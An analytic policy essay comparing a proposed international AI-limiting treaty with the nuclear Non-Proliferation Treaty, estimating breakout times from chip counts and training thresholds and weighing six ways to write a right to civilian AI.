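Civilian AI programmes would come closest to a near-weapons capability under a ban on all military AI. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can help to plan them for an army, perhaps without any new training. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a large fleet of civilian drones, whose owner would have to convince other states that it could not quickly turn them to military use. The paper proposes hardware that enforces agreed rules, which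 might let other states verify that a new weapon is set up only for defence. But governments are unlikely to accept such a broad ban, and those with the most AI have the least reason to give up AI-enabled weapons, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls increasingly essential to military strength.

A ban on a specific ability would target what people fear more directly. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of a rule requiring developers to stop training a large model if its offensive cyber abilities reach a certain level on an objective benchmark. But developers find out what a model can do by testing it, so they may learn that a model is forbidden only after they have built it. Many dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can find the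 same flaws for an attacker, and a government that wanted to attack would only need to give it different prompts.

A limit on training computation is the easiest to check but the least closely related to harm. It gives latent capability a fairly clear meaning, because anyone can calculate how long a given number of chips would take to exceed the limit.

### The same chips, people and methods

The first step of the argument is true of large general-purpose models, but less true of civilian AI as a whole, since most people use AI without training any. Scher and colleagues point out that with the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one. Inspectors could therefore allow a data centre to run existing models but limit the speed of its cables so that it could not train large new ones. Its owner would get the benefits without carrying out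 the most sensitive step, like the owner of a power reactor that uses imported fuel.

Undoing the restriction would be easier than building an enrichment plant. An owner with faster networking equipment in storage could install it, probably in much less time than it takes to build a centrifuge hall.

Running a model may also become dangerous. If a model can do AI research, a state could run thousands of copies in its civilian data centres and make progress in that research without a large training run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much in this way. That judgement is more than a year old and becomes less reassuring as models improve.

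People are the hardest part of the programme to restrict. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their agreement would forbid. A right to develop civilian models would keep many of these people employed and their skills current, much as civilian nuclear assistance does for nuclear engineers.

### A breakout example

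The figures in this example are calculated from stated assumptions, and nobody has observed a breakout of this kind. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 at 16-bit precision. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to finish training runs of three sizes. The first two sizes are the thresholds in the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, and the third is 25 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

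| Chips | 10²² operations (approval needed above this) | 10²⁴ operations (banned above this) | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 145 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, rather than the five years in the table, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent use of the chips' capacity. Their assumptions would divide all the times in the table by about two and a half.

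The draft would let an owner keep up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. That limit looks sensible, because a cluster that small would have to run secretly for years to break the ban, and nobody is likely to do that. The latent capability would be in the large declared data centres, which the draft lets states keep under monitoring. A state with 100,000 chips in one such centre could cross the ban's threshold in seven hours. Inspectors on site might notice within minutes, but other governments could hardly agree on a response the same day.

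However, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not equivalent to a bomb. It would use a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, and Scher and colleagues chose the limit because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods. A state that wanted a model more dangerous than those already in use would probably need a run closer to the one in the last column, which takes 100,000 chips almost five months. A state that seizes its own plutonium has at most weeks of work left if everything else is ready. The AI case therefore gives more warning, at least until the methods improve.

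The warning time also depends on what the state already has when it starts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. A state that had the chips but no data centre would therefore need about 9 to 17 months in total. Scher and colleagues think that if the world had eliminated its existing chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more. So a right to operate large data centres would shorten the warning time far more than a right to use AI services would.

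These times leave out data preparation, failed experiments and work after the main training run. A government could do some of this in advance, just as it could prepare the non-nuclear parts of a bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as open research questions how long an actor would need to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. Estimates of Iran's breakout time also required assumptions, but analysts at least knew how much uranium a bomb needs.

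Other governments could use the five months to interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could sabotage a threatening AI project fairly easily, by cyberattack or in the extreme case by bombing the data centre. A data centre with 100,000 chips is a large fixed target, as Natanz was. But rivals would have to act before training finished, because afterwards the state could copy the model to other places. Barnett and Scher add that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace only if rivals can see each other's projects, which is another reason to want inspectors inside the data centres.

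### Why the warning gets shorter

Better algorithms shorten all these times. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the 145 days become 48 after one year, 16 after two and 5 after three. After three years, sixteen chips would need about ten weeks, instead of five years, to match what 10²⁴ operations achieve today. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

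Finke expects models to keep improving even under a low limit on computation, because developers would find better training data and methods.

The number of chips also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind. If it broke the agreement at once, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it waited two years, it would need less than six, because the permitted data centres would have grown. The leader would then have less than half the original warning, even though neither country had cheated in the meantime and the gap between their models had not changed.

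Gan then estimates how long the agreement would remain worth its cost to both countries, given that shorter warning requires more monitoring. In his example, this is about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is never worth its cost. By comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause. Gan chose his inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the durations are not reliable forecasts, but the mechanism is convincing, and a right to expand civilian data centres would protect the growth that shortens the warning.

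He also assumes in his model that four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of research, because a laboratory also needs ideas and time for experiments. Simple division can therefore underestimate the time needed. The times in the table suit a state repeating a training run it already understands, but they are too short for one that has to discover something new.

### Chips, weights and nuclear material

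Inspectors can monitor a state's latent nuclear capability because most of it lies in material and plants. AI capability lies partly in chips, which resemble nuclear equipment in some ways, and partly in model weights, which have no close nuclear equivalent.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, with measurement errors | Yes, if the chips are in large clusters | No, because copies leave no trace in the original |
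| Who can produce it? | States with enrichment or reprocessing plants | A few companies | Developers, and then anybody with a copy |
| How long is it useful? | Practically for ever | A few years | Until better models replace it |
| Can a state give it back? | Yes | Yes | Only if it has kept no copy |

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex plants, with AI models, which spread cheaply once developers release the weights. A treaty right to hold a model would therefore be hard to revoke in practice. Suppliers can stop selling uranium to a state that breaks the rules, and can sometimes recover what they sold, but a state that already has a model can keep using it after its right to do so is suspended.

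A permitted model may also be dangerous itself. To get bomb material from ordinary reactor fuel, a state must enrich the fuel further or reprocess it after use, and inspectors know how to look for the plants that do this. A model can become more dangerous without further training if people find better ways to use it. Scher and colleagues note that new prompting methods could make an old model much better at a critical task, so their technical body could test models that developers had trained within the limits. If a permitted model failed a test after its developer had published it, the body could do little.

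The biggest difference concerns purpose. Under the Foster criteria, other governments look for evidence that a state's nuclear work is for a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state that rushes to develop powerful AI and accidentally loses control of it endangers every other state. This could happen even if the developers had an entirely civilian purpose and inspectors had confirmed it. A right to AI "for peaceful purposes", copied from Article IV, would protect such a project. The clause would have to require safety as well as peaceful intent, and governments agree even less about what makes an AI system safe than about what makes an enrichment plant peaceful. Some also think the danger is remote and would see a safety requirement as an excuse to hold them back.

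Chips make AI easier to monitor because few companies supply the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalent chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. Below 100 chips, the search may become quite difficult. Inspectors therefore have the best chance of finding the large clusters that could break out within months.

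Chips also wear out or become obsolete. If Japan stopped reprocessing, its plutonium would still be usable in a century, but a state that lost access to new chips would fall behind within a few years. Suppliers of AI chips would therefore keep their influence over a customer for much longer than suppliers of centrifuges do. They would not have this influence over a state that makes its own chips, and China already produces some.

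### How closely others follow

A right to hold models would add little if everybody could already download good ones. Finke, citing a 2026 estimate, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so the gap roughly indicates how far freely available models trail the best closed ones. But the estimate compares countries, and the lag for freely available models would be longer if Chinese companies kept their best models private.

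If the lag is near seven months, a government with no AI industry needs no treaty right to get a model that was close to the best in the world about a year ago. It can also train the model further. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone with 16 chips could spend 18 days adding 10²² operations of training to a published model without asking permission.

A short lag also makes it risky for one country to stop alone. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan is somewhat more optimistic, because he expects the follower to slow down as it catches up. In his scenario, about four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas. As the gap closes, fewer of these are left to learn from, so closing a six-month gap takes 12 months.

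Stricter secrecy might lengthen the lag, but not by much, judging by nuclear history. Hatz describes Ord's work on the Manhattan Project, which lost important secrets to Soviet spies despite very strict security. Ord concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader even if the leader took similar precautions.

### Do the leading states have it already?

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still doubt that a right to civilian AI matters. The United States and China already have the chips, the models and the staff. No treaty grants or forbids these things, so a right would only describe what the two countries already do.

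This is largely correct about what the two countries can do today. But proponents of a right would put it in an agreement that also limits AI, which would leave both countries able to do less than they can now. Finding what the right adds therefore means comparing that agreement with and without it. A right to peaceful technology can give a state permission, a claim to assistance, or legitimacy, and the value of each varies widely between states.

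For the two leaders, permission matters most. The nuclear-weapon states never depended on Article IV for a latent capability, because they already had bombs. If an AI agreement banned the most advanced systems for everyone, the two leaders could not lawfully keep any, and their data centres would become the largest latent capability in the world. A right to keep and expand those data centres would then be very valuable to them, but dangerous for the agreement. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leaders have no use for assistance, but legitimacy would help each of them refuse the other's requests to close data centres.

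The right would probably change most for countries such as France, India, Japan and South Korea, which have good engineers but depend on imported chips. If it included a claim to buy chips, a country might go from 1,000 of them to 100,000, which would shorten the largest training run in the breakout table from 40 years to 145 days. Even without an enforceable claim, the country could present a refusal to sell as discrimination, as Brazil and Iran have done with nuclear technology. A supplier that wanted to sell anyway could use the same argument. These countries could end up with AI capabilities that, like Japan's nuclear capability, are lawful, inspected and much larger than they could easily have built alone.

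A right to civilian AI would give countries with almost no chips a permission they could not use. They can already download published models, and they lack the chips to train large ones. An enforceable right to assistance would change their position, but the drafters of the NPT refused to make assistance a duty, and the owners of AI chips would probably refuse too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses proposals for groups of states to build large computing facilities for the Global South, and warns that poorer countries could end up with equipment they can use but cannot govern. For countries with almost no chips, the value of a right is mainly political, because they can ask for something in return for joining the treaty.

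The sceptic's point is therefore strongest for the leaders' present technology and weakest for the middle group. The sceptic also overlooks later negotiations, in which a right to existing chips would help any state, including the leaders, resist tighter limits.

### Six ways to write the clause

Negotiators would not have to copy Article IV. The table lists six options, some of which they could combine.

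| Clause | Nuclear precedent | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| No right to civilian AI | The nuclear powers' early drafts of the NPT | States that fear exclusion refuse to join |
| A right up to a fixed quantity | Iran's limits in the 2015 deal | The same quantity becomes more dangerous every year |
| A right conditional on inspection | Safeguards and the Additional Protocol | Inspectors see an open breakout but cannot stop it |
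| Access to services without owning chips | The UAE's purchase of foreign reactor fuel | The supplier cuts the customer off |
| Shared facilities | The international authority proposed in 1946 | States cannot agree on control, or the host seizes the site |
| Return of chips on withdrawal | France's proposals after North Korea left the NPT | The departing state refuses, and keeps the weights anyway |

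Leaving out a right to civilian AI would give the agreement's managers the most freedom to tighten limits. It would not remove any state's latent capability, since states could still keep every chip the agreement did not forbid. The main risk is political, as it was with the NPT before its drafters added Article IV. An AI agreement led by the United States and China might bring in other countries through pressure and trade, but countries that joined reluctantly would have good reason to look for ways around it.

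A right to a fixed number of chips or operations would be clear, and inspectors could check it. But if algorithms improved threefold each year, keeping the 145 days constant would mean cutting a permitted fleet of 100,000 chips to about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three, and no government would call that a right. The clause could instead fix the warning time, say six months, and let a technical body work out how many chips this allows. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal similarly chose limits that would give a year's warning, but they wrote the quantities into the deal. With AI, those quantities would be out of date almost at once.

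Critics of inspection often understate its record. Baker examined the strongest inspection system for each kind of nuclear treaty and found no known major failure, although only a few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under those systems. Older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared sites. Baker recommends starting with limited AI inspections that can be expanded later, as nuclear inspections were. This is sensible, but the right to civilian AI should be conditional from the start on accepting the expanded inspections. The NPT required safeguards but did not commit states to accepting stronger ones later, so Brazil can still refuse the Additional Protocol.

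Scher and colleagues concede that methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones. A conditional right therefore also needs a penalty for states that break out openly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a scheme in which a state that persistently failed to comply would lose its certification and face restrictions on connecting to the infrastructure the scheme governs. This would hurt a state that relied on others for computing power, but it would have little effect on one with 100,000 chips of its own.

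Giving states access to AI services without ownership does the most to limit latent capability while still offering them something they want. Most hospitals, companies and ministries need a working model and have no interest in owning the chips. But the supplier could switch the service off, and fear of a similar cutoff in nuclear fuel leads some governments to want their own enrichment plants.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a developer could put its model on special devices held by another state, which could then use the model privately but not copy it. If the hardware proved secure enough to keep a government from extracting the weights, this would address the fear of being cut off better than any fuel bank has, because the developer could not revoke access. But that would remain true even if the model later turned out to be dangerous. Suppliers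 would have to choose between a service that customers can depend on and one that suppliers can stop in an emergency.

Shared facilities would revive the 1946 plan for international control. Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues return to this idea, while acknowledging how much sovereignty states would have to give up. Part of the plan may be easier with chips than with uranium. Special hardware could require several states to approve any large training run, so a government that seized a data centre with 100,000 chips could not use them for such a run on its own. Scher and colleagues also suggest placing important data centres in third countries, much as Britain and France hold most of Japan's plutonium. States would still have to agree on who decides what the shared chips are used for. They failed to agree on the equivalent question for nuclear facilities in 1946, when only the United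 States had anything to give up.

Any of these clauses needs a rule for states that leave. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a departing state must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or make them permanently unusable, under supervision. This goes well beyond anything in the NPT, and an equivalent nuclear rule would have covered the plants that North Korea built itself. A state determined to keep its chips could still refuse. The draft relies on the threat of attack to discourage this, though it also mentions, as an option, switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's clusters.

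Finke recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, so that a member can react if a rival outside the agreement starts building a large data centre. Four months is short even for an ordinary treaty, since nearly three quarters of the 86 agreements in one survey had longer periods. A longer period mainly helps the remaining members if the withdrawing state's chips are removed early in that period. A state with 100,000 chips could complete two 145-day training runs during a year's notice, and no clause could recover the model it had trained. The agreement should therefore require the state to disable its largest clusters within weeks of giving notice.
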